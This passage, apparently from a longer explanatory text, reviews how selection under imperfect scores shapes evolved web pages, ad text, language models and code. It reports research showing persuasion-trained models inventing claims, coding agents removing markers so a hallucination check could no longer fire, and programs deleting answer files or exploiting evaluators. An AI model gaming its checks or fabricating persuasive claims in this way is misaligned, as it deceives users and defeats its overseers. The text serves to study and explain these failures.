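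Each display puts another copy of a headline in front of a reader, so the number of displays is the headline's fitness. An A/B test changes fitness once, at the end, while a bandit changes it continuously. Neither method produces new headlines, so a search that evolves content also needs a variation operator.

### Evolving a web page

Sentient Technologies' product Ascend evolves whole page designs. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, explain that a designer first lists the page elements that may change, such as the background colour and the wording of a button, and the options for each. A page is then a list of choices, one per element. Ascend encodes each choice as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the second of three background colours becomes 0 1 0. Recombination takes each element from one of two parent pages,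 and mutation changes one element at random. The resulting pages are nearly always usable because the designer supplied every option.

One customer was a media site that connects people with online courses. The score was the conversion rate, the share of visitors who take the action the site's owners want. The designers chose nine elements with two to nine options each, which gave 381,024 possible pages. Testing each one on 2,000 visitors would take about 762 million visitors.

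Ascend started with 37 pages close to the existing design, most differing from it in a single element. It did not start with random combinations because real visitors would have seen many bad pages. In each generation, Ascend created as many new pages as it already had, showed each new and old page to about 2,000 more visitors, and kept the half with the better scores. A page's score therefore became more reliable with each generation it survived.

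The search ran for 60 days and four generations, and tested 111 pages in 599,008 user interactions. The original page converted 5.61% of visitors and the best evolved page 8.22%, a gain of 46.6%. A separate A/B test with about 6,500 interactions then measured a gain of 43.5%. The winner's curse would predict a slightly lower second figure, but the test was too small to distinguish 43.5% from 46.6%. Either gain is too large to be luck, since about 1,500 visitors per page are enough to detect a difference of that size.

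The best pages had a bright background that stood out from a fixed blue banner, a white button with black text, and the words "Get Started" or "Find my Program" instead of "Request Info". The colours worked as a combination, so a designer who tested the background and the button separately could easily have rejected both changes.

This case comes from the company that sold the system. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports gains of 10–200% on hundreds of web interfaces, a range too wide to show how typical the media site was.

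The media site's results also show signs of the winner's curse. The highest estimated conversion rate jumped at the start of each generation, when some new pages had done well with only a few visitors, and fell as more visitors arrived. Qiu and Miikkulainen later acknowledged that the winner of such a search is probably "one that got lucky with evaluations". They proposed saving about 10% of each generation's traffic for a final contest between the best pages of all generations. In this contest, a bandit algorithm repeatedly drops the worst page. In tests with simulated visitors, this made the choice of winner more reliable.

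### Language models that learn from clicks

Ascend can only combine options that a designer has supplied, while a language model can write new ones. Live readers are scarce, so the system in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) uses a predictor trained on past A/B tests to guide generative models towards promising advertisements. A live test then shows the weaker ones to fewer readers. On the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, a model wrote 30 headlines per advertisement and the platform showed each user the one closest to their profile. According to *Beyond Quality* (2025), this raised the click rate by 1.4%.

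Companies can also train the language model itself on clicks, so that what it learns from one advertisement affects all the others it writes. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at Meta. The researchers collected pairs of past advertisements that were identical except for their text, and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair got more clicks. They then trained a language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly, and penalised length because the texts otherwise became too long.

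The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers. The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% over a model that only imitated good advertisements. Advertisers still chose which texts to run, and they created 18.5% more variations with the new model. The study's main results cover clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so they can't show whether the texts became more or less truthful.

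*Interactor* (2026) describes a system that has written descriptions for most of a search engine's advertisements since late May 2026. Its live test covered over 140,000 advertisers and 60 million displays, and checked that the number of daily users and searches per person didn't change significantly. These checks would reveal users leaving, but could miss users who were misled and stayed.

### Moloch's Bargain

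El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how training on an audience's preferences affects a language model's honesty. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, election campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. The instructions for every task told the models to stay faithful to the source.

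For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two versions of a text. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou discarded the less popular version and trained the model to imitate the winner, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The process amounts to one round of selection among texts, although the winners influence later texts through the model's weights instead of being copied directly.

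El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. The table shows how often the audience preferred a model trained with text feedback to the untrained one, and how often GPT-4o flagged the texts as harmful before and after training.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Type of harmful text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
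| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
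| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harmful text became more common in nine of the ten rows. In one sales pitch for a watch case, the trained model added that the case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, but the article had reported at least 78.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, but this was an increase from 9 to about 13 pitches in 1,024. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose by 6.3 percentage points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from a run where sales rose by 5.9 points.

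The measures of harm were crude as well. GPT-4o flagged a text as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the source, which caught true numbers from elsewhere and missed false claims without numbers. Populism was measured by the use of phrases such as "take back", which needn't involve any falsehood.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the gains in popularity were mostly larger. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, while disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The evidence is therefore stronger for misrepresentation in sales and populism than for the other harms.

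It is also unclear how far the audience caused these changes. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but training a model on its own writing may change its style whichever texts the audience prefers. Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding a condition with randomly chosen parents. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would provide the same check.

### Can simulated audiences stand in for people?

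To test one of their results on people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Training therefore made the descriptions more appealing to people too, at least when they had no money at stake. But El and Zou didn't test whether people preferred the misleading descriptions in particular. Real customers may also know more about a product than the simulated ones did, or return it if it doesn't match its description.

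Other evidence on simulated audiences is mixed. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) cites a system, SimAB, that matched the results of 67% of 47 real tests. Guessing between two versions would give 50%, and with so few tests the true rate could be from about 53% to 79%. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve real studies of where people first click on a page and found misleading clicks and explanations. Giving the simulated people detailed personalities made only a superficial difference.

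Simulation can also undo the benefit of random assignment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that two simulated users with the same description can take on different traits once they see different versions. The two groups are then no longer alike, so a difference in their responses may come from the users instead of the versions. A simulated audience may also favour text in its own style, as El and Zou acknowledge.

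#### Later evidence on honesty

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a different setting. Models played prosecutors who argued from a fixed list of evidence in historical trials at London's Old Bailey court, and a simulated juror stated its belief in the defendant's guilt. Training rewarded only the change in this belief. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Because the evidence list was fixed, inventions were easier to identify than in El and Zou's tasks. However, the same language model played the juror and judged which claims were invented.

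Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for dishonest or coercive methods, the models used these methods less than half as often, but were also less persuasive than models trained without the penalty.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), however, found no statistically clear effect on deception after 50 steps of reward training. Wei and colleagues' main experiment used 100 steps, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

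The best evidence from real people concerns political conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 language models, in which 466,769 of the models' claims were checked. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and different prompts by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. This supports El and Zou's main concern without relying on a simulated audience, although the participants were not choosing between real advertisements or candidates.

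### How a crowd differs from a test script

A sales pitch consists entirely of claims, and the people who score it often have no other information about the product. Its score can therefore rise because it describes a good product clearly or because it misrepresents a bad one. A sorting program's running time, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the program claims about itself. In AlphaEvolve's loop, an automatic check also discards wrong answers before they get a score, but few advertisements can be fact-checked in a comparable way.

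A more sceptical audience doesn't solve this if it can't check what it reads. By the end of training in Wei and colleagues' trials, 73% of the arguments contained false information when the juror was neutral, and nearly all did when the juror was sceptical.

People also get tired of what they see. A bright button may attract clicks partly because it is new, and lose this advantage once visitors are used to it. Readers disappointed by a headline may ignore similar ones, so the success of one variant can lower the scores of its descendants. A long search can also raise its score by changing what its audience wants.

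Scores based on people's responses go out of date. An archived headline may no longer get the clicks it once did, whereas an archived sorting program will take as long as it did before on the same machine and test file. Miikkulainen and colleagues observed that good page designs often perform worse as seasons and other trends change. They suggested keeping the search running permanently on a small share of visitors and adopting a new design whenever it clearly beats the old one.

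## What does selection find when the score is imperfect?

Selection copies the variants with the highest scores, whatever produced those scores. A sorting program may run fast because its method is better, or because it skips half the records and the test checks only the first few lines of output. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, although nothing in the process has to intend to deceive or even represent what the designer wanted.

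Shortcuts are also often easier to reach than real improvements. Skipping records may take a single edit, while a better sorting method may take several, so the variation operator is likely to produce the shortcut first.

### Four cases from digital evolution

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of such outcomes from researchers who run evolutionary searches.

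| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them turning a somersault |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Gentle braking for aircraft landing on a carrier | Mechanical stress in a physics simulator | Forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero |
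| Neural networks that learn which objects are poisonous | Correct choices about what to eat | Networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating |

The networks succeeded because the experiment always alternated food and poison. Randomising the order fixed this. The braking system exploited a limit on the size of the numbers the simulator could store. Numbers above that limit rolled over to zero. Robert Feldt, who ran that experiment in 1997, became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately on a problem he had expected to be hard.

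Correcting a score can open another loophole. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far its initially lowest block rose above the ground. The new winners had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole upwards as they fell head first, and some scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

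These stories can't show how common reward hacking is, because the organisers picked the best of 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the score and the intention is probably the most common reason digital evolution surprises people.

### How much of a high score is error?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A simple model shows how far this is true. Each variant has a true value T, and the evaluator adds an error E to produce the score S:

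S = T + E

Suppose T and E are independent and each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 variants scores 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 on average.

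To find the winner's true value, note that T and E have the same distribution. Someone who knows only their sum has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other, so on average each accounts for half:

average true value at score s = s / 2

The winner's true value is therefore about 1.8 on average, half its score. Selection has still helped, since a random variant has an average true value of 0. If the designer could select by true value, the best of the 100 would average 2.5, so selecting by the flawed score achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

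The share of the score that is real is Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), which is the heritability h² from the winner's curse formula. It equals one half here because the two variances are equal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect regressional Goodhart and describes it as the easiest form to deal with, because statistics can determine how much to discount a score. Discounting gives a more accurate estimate but doesn't always improve the choice, since halving every score leaves the same variant in first place.

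The same arithmetic applies whether errors change from test to test or stay the same, but repeated testing reduces only errors that change. If the error is independent in each test, averaging four tests cuts its variance to 1/4 and raises the winner's average true value from 1.8 to 2.2. Averaging does not reduce an error caused by a fixed flaw in the evaluator, because all four tests give the same wrong score.

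### Rare but very large errors

A normal distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. In the model above, only about one error in 30,000 exceeds 4. A variant with a very high score therefore usually has a high true value too, and a longer search keeps producing better winners. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, very large ones are still rare, but a long search is likely to encounter one.

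Suppose one variant in 100 triggers a bug that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score, and good and bad variants are equally likely to trigger it. Any variant with the bug then beats every variant without it, and the winner is the one whose bug adds the most. The winner's true value averages about 0, the same as that of a variant picked at random.

| Variants tested | Winner's true value without the bug | Chance that at least one variant has the bug | Winner's average true value when the bug is possible |
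|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | over 99% | 0.00 |

Testing more variants always helps without the bug, but with it the average result gets worse after about 25 variants, even though the winning score keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved more general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. With normal errors, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. With errors that follow a power law and have heavier tails than the true values, the correlation can become negative. In that case, they estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14% could be counterproductive even if the overall correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require an overall correlation of 0.99995.

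Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied language models trained on the scores of a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They showed that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some trained models can reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors. This is some reassurance about those reward models, but it doesn't carry over to software tests, where a single overflow can give a disastrous variant a perfect score.

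*Embedded Agency* uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases where strong optimisation leads outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. These cases are harder to anticipate because ordinary variants show little sign of the problem. For example, Feldt's simulator may have been accurate for every braking force an engineer would have tried.

### Errors that variants cause

If the error in a score is independent of the true value, the selected variants can't be worse on average than a random choice, even when the error is heavy-tailed. They can be worse when the same feature raises the error and lowers the true value. For example, skipping records makes a sorting program faster on the test but leaves its output incomplete.

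Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the model to such cases. If T has variance a, E has variance b and their covariance is c, the share of a high score that reflects true value is:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

A negative c means that worse variants tend to have larger errors. As long as true values vary more than errors do, this fraction stays positive and selection still helps. But if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. The scores have variance 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, as in the first example, so the best of 100 variants again scores about 3.5, but its average true value is −0.9. Someone who saw only the scores from both searches could not tell which one was harmful.

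Variants can also cause errors by changing the scoring process. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, a program-repair system compared each variant's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One variant deleted those files when it ran. The scoring code gave perfect marks when the files were missing, so all the variants then appeared flawless and the score could no longer distinguish between them.

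*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its results as unlikely to cover manipulation of the score, because the language models in its experiments were not capable enough to attempt it. The deleted files show that manipulation does not always require such capability, since random edits are enough if the variants can access what the score depends on.

#### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

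A more recent case comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine*, in which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents edit their own scaffolds. They used this system to try to fix a fault in the underlying language model, which sometimes made up a tool call and its result without running the tool. For example, it could claim that a program had passed tests that had not been run.

To detect when a model was imitating a tool use, Zhang and colleagues had the agents' code add special markers to the record of every real tool use. If the markers then appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating one. One variant reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but its code had stopped writing the markers, so the fault remained and the check could no longer detect it. Another variant reduced the fault without interfering with the check, but scored only 1.67. Selection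 by score alone would therefore have favoured the first variant.

Zhang and colleagues don't say how they first noticed the problem. They monitored changes to the code as well as the scores, and the archive kept each variant's history, so they could identify the edit that removed the markers.

The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from them. Such cases were more common when the agents could see that code. Hiding it was not enough, because the evidence it examined still came from code that the agents could edit. The edit replaced the markers with a tidier format for recording tool use, so it may have been meant as an ordinary clean-up, but selection would have favoured it whatever the intent.

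### Matching the repair to the fault

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved code for eleven problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs and balancing work between processors. They chose this field because running a system on typical workloads usually shows whether a change has improved it. They still concluded that the method is "only as good as the evaluators guiding it".

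Researchers used a language model to classify the failures in 420 records of evolutionary searches. About a third were programs that failed to run or used too many resources, and roughly half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so were final programs that ran but were flawed, including those that exploited the evaluator. Reward hacking was therefore a minority of the recognised failures, though this count leaves out any exploit that passed as a success.

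Even a rare exploit can also matter. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one variant with an inflated score can dominate the selection of parents and spread its exploit through the whole population.

The right repair depends on whether the score is noisy, wrong or open to tampering.

**A noisy score** changes when the same variant is tested again, and more testing makes it more reliable. To save money, the Darwin Gödel Machine concentrates the extra tests on promising agents. On its main benchmark, each agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. Only agents that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two attempt another 140.

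A wrong score can be repeatable. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for a better scaffold for agents that write secure code. The winning scaffold scored 100% on 30 tasks, with every program working and every attack blocked, compared with a combined score of 46.7 for the original scaffold. When the researchers inspected records of its work, they found the code was not secure. Rerunning the same 30 tasks would probably have produced the same perfect score.

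Cheng and colleagues give other examples of wrong scores. Some variants handled more work per second by exceeding delay limits that the score did not enforce. Others worked well only on the workloads in the test. For example, one task was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any moment, and schedulers evolved with a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns.

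To deal with wrong scores, they recommend more varied workloads, combined measures of correctness, efficiency and robustness, and tests designed to expose cheating. They suggest filtering candidates with a cheap simulation, then testing the survivors in increasingly realistic ones and finally on the real system. Held-out tests can reveal the problem too, as the private contest tests did in the study by Pelleriti and colleagues.

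When a score combines several measures, someone has to decide how much each one counts. For a load-balancing problem, Cheng and colleagues struggled to weigh an even distribution of work against the speed of the balancing program, and settled on equal weights. If those weights don't match what users need, the search will optimise for the wrong trade-off.

**A score that variants can tamper with** may measure the right thing until one does. More tests don't help if the variant can affect all of them. The solution is to put the scoring process where variants can't affect it. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), language models improve another agent's scaffold. They can read the answers and scores, which they need to diagnose failures, but can write only to the scaffold and a workspace. Each test then gives a fixed copy of the scaffold the tasks without the answers, and the scoring code stays outside the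 sandbox.

Limits on what evolved programs may use or change have to be enforced in software. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search for rules about which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The evaluator didn't check that each variant kept only the permitted amount, and an evolved program exploited this. The researchers added the check and retested the program. In a later run, a variant changed code that was supposed to stay the same. OpenEvolve, the software running the search, let users mark code as off limits but didn't block edits to it. The new "best" variant scored the same as a system that discarded nothing, so the researchers rejected it and reported an earlier one.

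Listing known exploits in advance helps only partly. AlphaEvolve's developers gave their list to a critique agent that reviews the evaluator before a search starts. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the agent caught many common problems, but new exploits still appeared regularly. One user's search produced a program that redefined what the length of a list meant.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second check during the search. After a variant passes the evaluator, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Suspicious variants can't become parents. This can stop a crude exploit from spreading, but the second agent is also an imperfect evaluator, and the search will keep any exploit that the agent misses.

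### When the judge changes too

Many searches use a language model as the judge, especially for writing and other work that a script can't score. The developers may revise the judge between rounds. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluator drift" for a change in the judge's criteria, and distinguish it from the distortion caused by a fixed but biased judge. A judge that always favours long answers is biased, and it has drifted if it favours them more than it did a month ago.

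*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the search progresses, because optimised outputs look less and less like the examples it learned from. This is a good reason to revise the judge, but the source of the new examples creates a risk.

Suppose a judge of product descriptions gives length half as much weight as clarity and gives truth no weight. If the three qualities vary independently and to the same degree, the winners will be clearer than average, half as far above average in length, and no more truthful than the rest. A new judge that learns from the winners what a good description looks like will acquire the same weights. The winners contain no information about truth, so revising the judge this way can't make it reward truth.

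Chance can make this worse. If one round's winners happen to be unusually long, the new judge will give length more weight, which favours even longer descriptions in the next round. Nothing in the loop reduces that weight again. Gong and colleagues warn that a judge's blind spots may grow this way, but they don't measure the effect.

Revision can work better when it starts from evidence that the judge's old scores were wrong than when it copies the winners, which assumes that the scores were right. In *EvoRS* (2026), a language model agent examined samples of writing and their scores during training. It found that many texts contained word-count tags, placeholders and leftover pieces of templates, and that some of these texts still scored highly, so it added a penalty for such leftovers. In a roleplay task, clearly different continuations of a story scored within about 0.01 of each other,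 and the agent concluded that the scoring failed to measure how well the text followed up on visible changes in the scene.

The agent must still recognise the mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites experiments in which models that relied entirely on their own judgements often failed to develop a reliable internal judge, and concludes that human preference data is still necessary. It also warns that a judge and the system it trains may adapt to each other until they settle on a less visible form of reward hacking.

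Drift also makes scores from different rounds incomparable. If the average rises from 7 to 8 after the judge is revised, the variants may have improved or the new judge may be more generous. Selection from an archive that mixes scores from both judges could favour newer parents even if they are no better. Rescoring the archived variants with the new judge puts them on the same scale, but only a fixed set of examples rated by people can show whether the new judge is better than the old one.

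## How can an optimiser gain influence nobody asked for?

A variant's fitness depends on its surroundings as well as its own quality. A variant gains influence when it changes those surroundings, such as the data it faces next, the people who use it, or how often anyone copies it. This can happen in three ways without anyone wanting it.

- The loop may reward variants that make their own future conditions easier. Simulations have demonstrated this effect.
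- A trait may spread because it brings more copies. This follows from simple mathematics, and experiments with microbes and language models support it. The extension to AIs that design their own successors is still only theory.
- An evolved program may pursue a goal for which influence is useful. Some trained networks do appear to plan, but the claim that selection would produce influence-seeking programs rests on argument.

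### Changing the conditions of the test

Suppose a news site scores its software on how accurately it predicts which article each visitor will click. The software can raise this score by predicting better or by making the visitors more predictable, for example by driving away those with unusual tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such changes can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the collision it predicted.

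Being able to raise its score this way may not affect what a system learns. If a predictor learns only from its latest error, its training doesn't reward it for making later visitors easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden". They tested whether an evolutionary loop could reveal it without changing how the system was scored.

In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. One version of the method regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include everything the originals have learned, so a habit that one learner picked up by chance can spread through the population.

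#### Two small tests

In one test, a learner guesses two random numbers each round and loses points for the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected error in the current round, but removes the randomness from the first number in the next. If that number normally has a variance of 1, the learner loses fewer points overall by making the worse guess.

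The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learning rule counted only the current reward, so the researchers expected learners to defect.

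The standard learners almost always behaved as expected in both tests without the evolutionary loop, but with it they often made the bad guess or cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and frequent copying gives that habit more chances to spread.

One explanation is that the loop measures performance at the end of an interval, by which time earlier cooperation has paid off. But the effect also appeared when the loop copied learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now has probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to have a higher reward. Suppose five learners all cooperate and score 0. If one starts defecting, it scores 0.5 and the loop copies it. Two rounds later, both defectors score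 −0.5 because each also defected in the previous round, so the loop starts replacing them with cooperators.

This correlation can mislead other methods too. Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates the value of each action, led to mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs without an evolutionary loop, but only from a specially chosen starting point. Leaving out the evolutionary loop therefore doesn't guarantee that an incentive stays hidden.

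#### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked that topic.

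The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without an evolutionary loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. With the loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Faster learning could explain some of this, since a more accurate recommender may change its users more. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those trained with the loop changed their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Learners may need to be fairly good before selection can exploit their effect on users, in which case a trial with a weak recommender could miss the problem.

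Recommendations change users in the simulation by design, so the experiment can't show how much real recommenders change them. The results also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Within those limits, the experiment shows that adding an evolutionary loop can change how a system reaches its score, even if the score stays the same.

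#### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner gives up reward now to improve the next round, a competitor gets the benefit.

In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without the loop. It worked less well with small populations and very frequent copying. Ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when copying happened after every round.

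In the simulated news site, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. The researchers think swapping doesn't suit this environment because the audiences become less alike, so good recommendations for one may be bad for the next. Swapping's main effect was to slow learning when there was no evolutionary loop.

The reasoning behind context swapping suggests that an online shop is less exposed if it assigns every visit to a random page design. A design that makes visitors easier to please then helps its competitors as much as itself, whereas a design with its own fixed group of visitors would keep the benefit. Random assignment removes only the advantage over other designs. Visitors may still change, and the shop may mistake this for an improvement in its pages.

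### Traits that bring more copies

Suppose one version of the company's sorting program has a button that sends a copy to a colleague. The button doesn't make sorting faster and nobody asked for it. But if versions with the button get 10% more copies than versions without it, the button will tend to spread.

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in any trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

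change in the average of z = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is the value of the trait in one variant. For the button, z is 1 if the variant has it and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of z is the share of variants with the button. A variant's fitness is f, and f̄ is the average fitness.

The first term measures selection. The covariance Cov(f, z) is positive if variants with the trait get more copies than average, and negative if they get fewer. Dividing by f̄ makes the covariance relative to the population's average number of copies.

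The second term measures changes during copying. z′ is the average trait value among a variant's offspring, so z′ − z is the difference between offspring and parent. The term averages this difference across parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring. If every copy is exact, the term is zero.

#### From 1% to a majority

Say 1% of variants have the button. Their fitness is 1.1 and everyone else's is 1, so the average fitness is 1.001. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is the share with it, times the share without it, times the difference in fitness:

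Cov(f, z) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099

Dividing by 1.001 gives an increase of about 0.099 percentage points, so the button's share rises from 1% to 1.099%.

It is easier to calculate later generations from the ratio of variants with the button to variants without it. This ratio starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The button passes half when the ratio exceeds 1:

1.1ᵗ > 99, so t > ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2

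The button's share is therefore 9.9% after 25 generations, a majority after 49 and 99% after 97. Someone checking early could easily dismiss it as rare, even though its advantage is the same throughout.

This calculation assumes a large population. If only one variant has the button, the button can die out by chance despite its advantage. Suppose the number of copies left by each variant with the button follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with an average of 1.1. The button then dies out about 82% of the time.

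#### When copies differ from their parents

If 2% of copies lose the button, the second term is negative. In the first generation, it reduces the button's share by about 0.022 percentage points, leaving a net gain of 0.077 points. If more than about 9% of copies lose the button, the losses outweigh its 10% advantage and it can't spread from a low level.

The variation operator can also add a trait. If a language model puts the button into 1% of the copies whose parents lacked it, the button's share rises by about 0.99 percentage points in the first generation, ten times as much as selection adds. A language model's tendencies can therefore spread a trait long before selection has much effect. When Pilgrim and colleagues chose parents at random, any rise in accuracy from rewriting prompts belonged to this second term.

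The Price equation describes how a trait spreads but doesn't explain why the trait is associated with higher fitness. If the edit that added the button also made sorting faster, the covariance would be positive even if nobody ever used the button. To find out whether the button itself leads to more copies, the company would have to compare versions that differ only in the button.

The terse prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' token-charging market are a real example of an unrequested trait that spread because it brought more copies.

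### When AIs design their successors

If z is fitness, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which can't be negative. With exact copying, average fitness therefore never falls. This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. But if copies differ from their parents, average fitness can fall.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what happens when these differences are large and deliberate. DNA mutations are usually small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI may design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore represents possible programs as an infinite tree, where each program branches to the successors it might design and each branch has a probability. The process never returns to an earlier program.

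In this model, people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get. They don't control which successors a program proposes.

#### The lineage exponent

Harris shows that a program's long-term success depends on what he calls its lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which its lineage grows per generation over a very long time:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the lineage after s generations)^(1/s)

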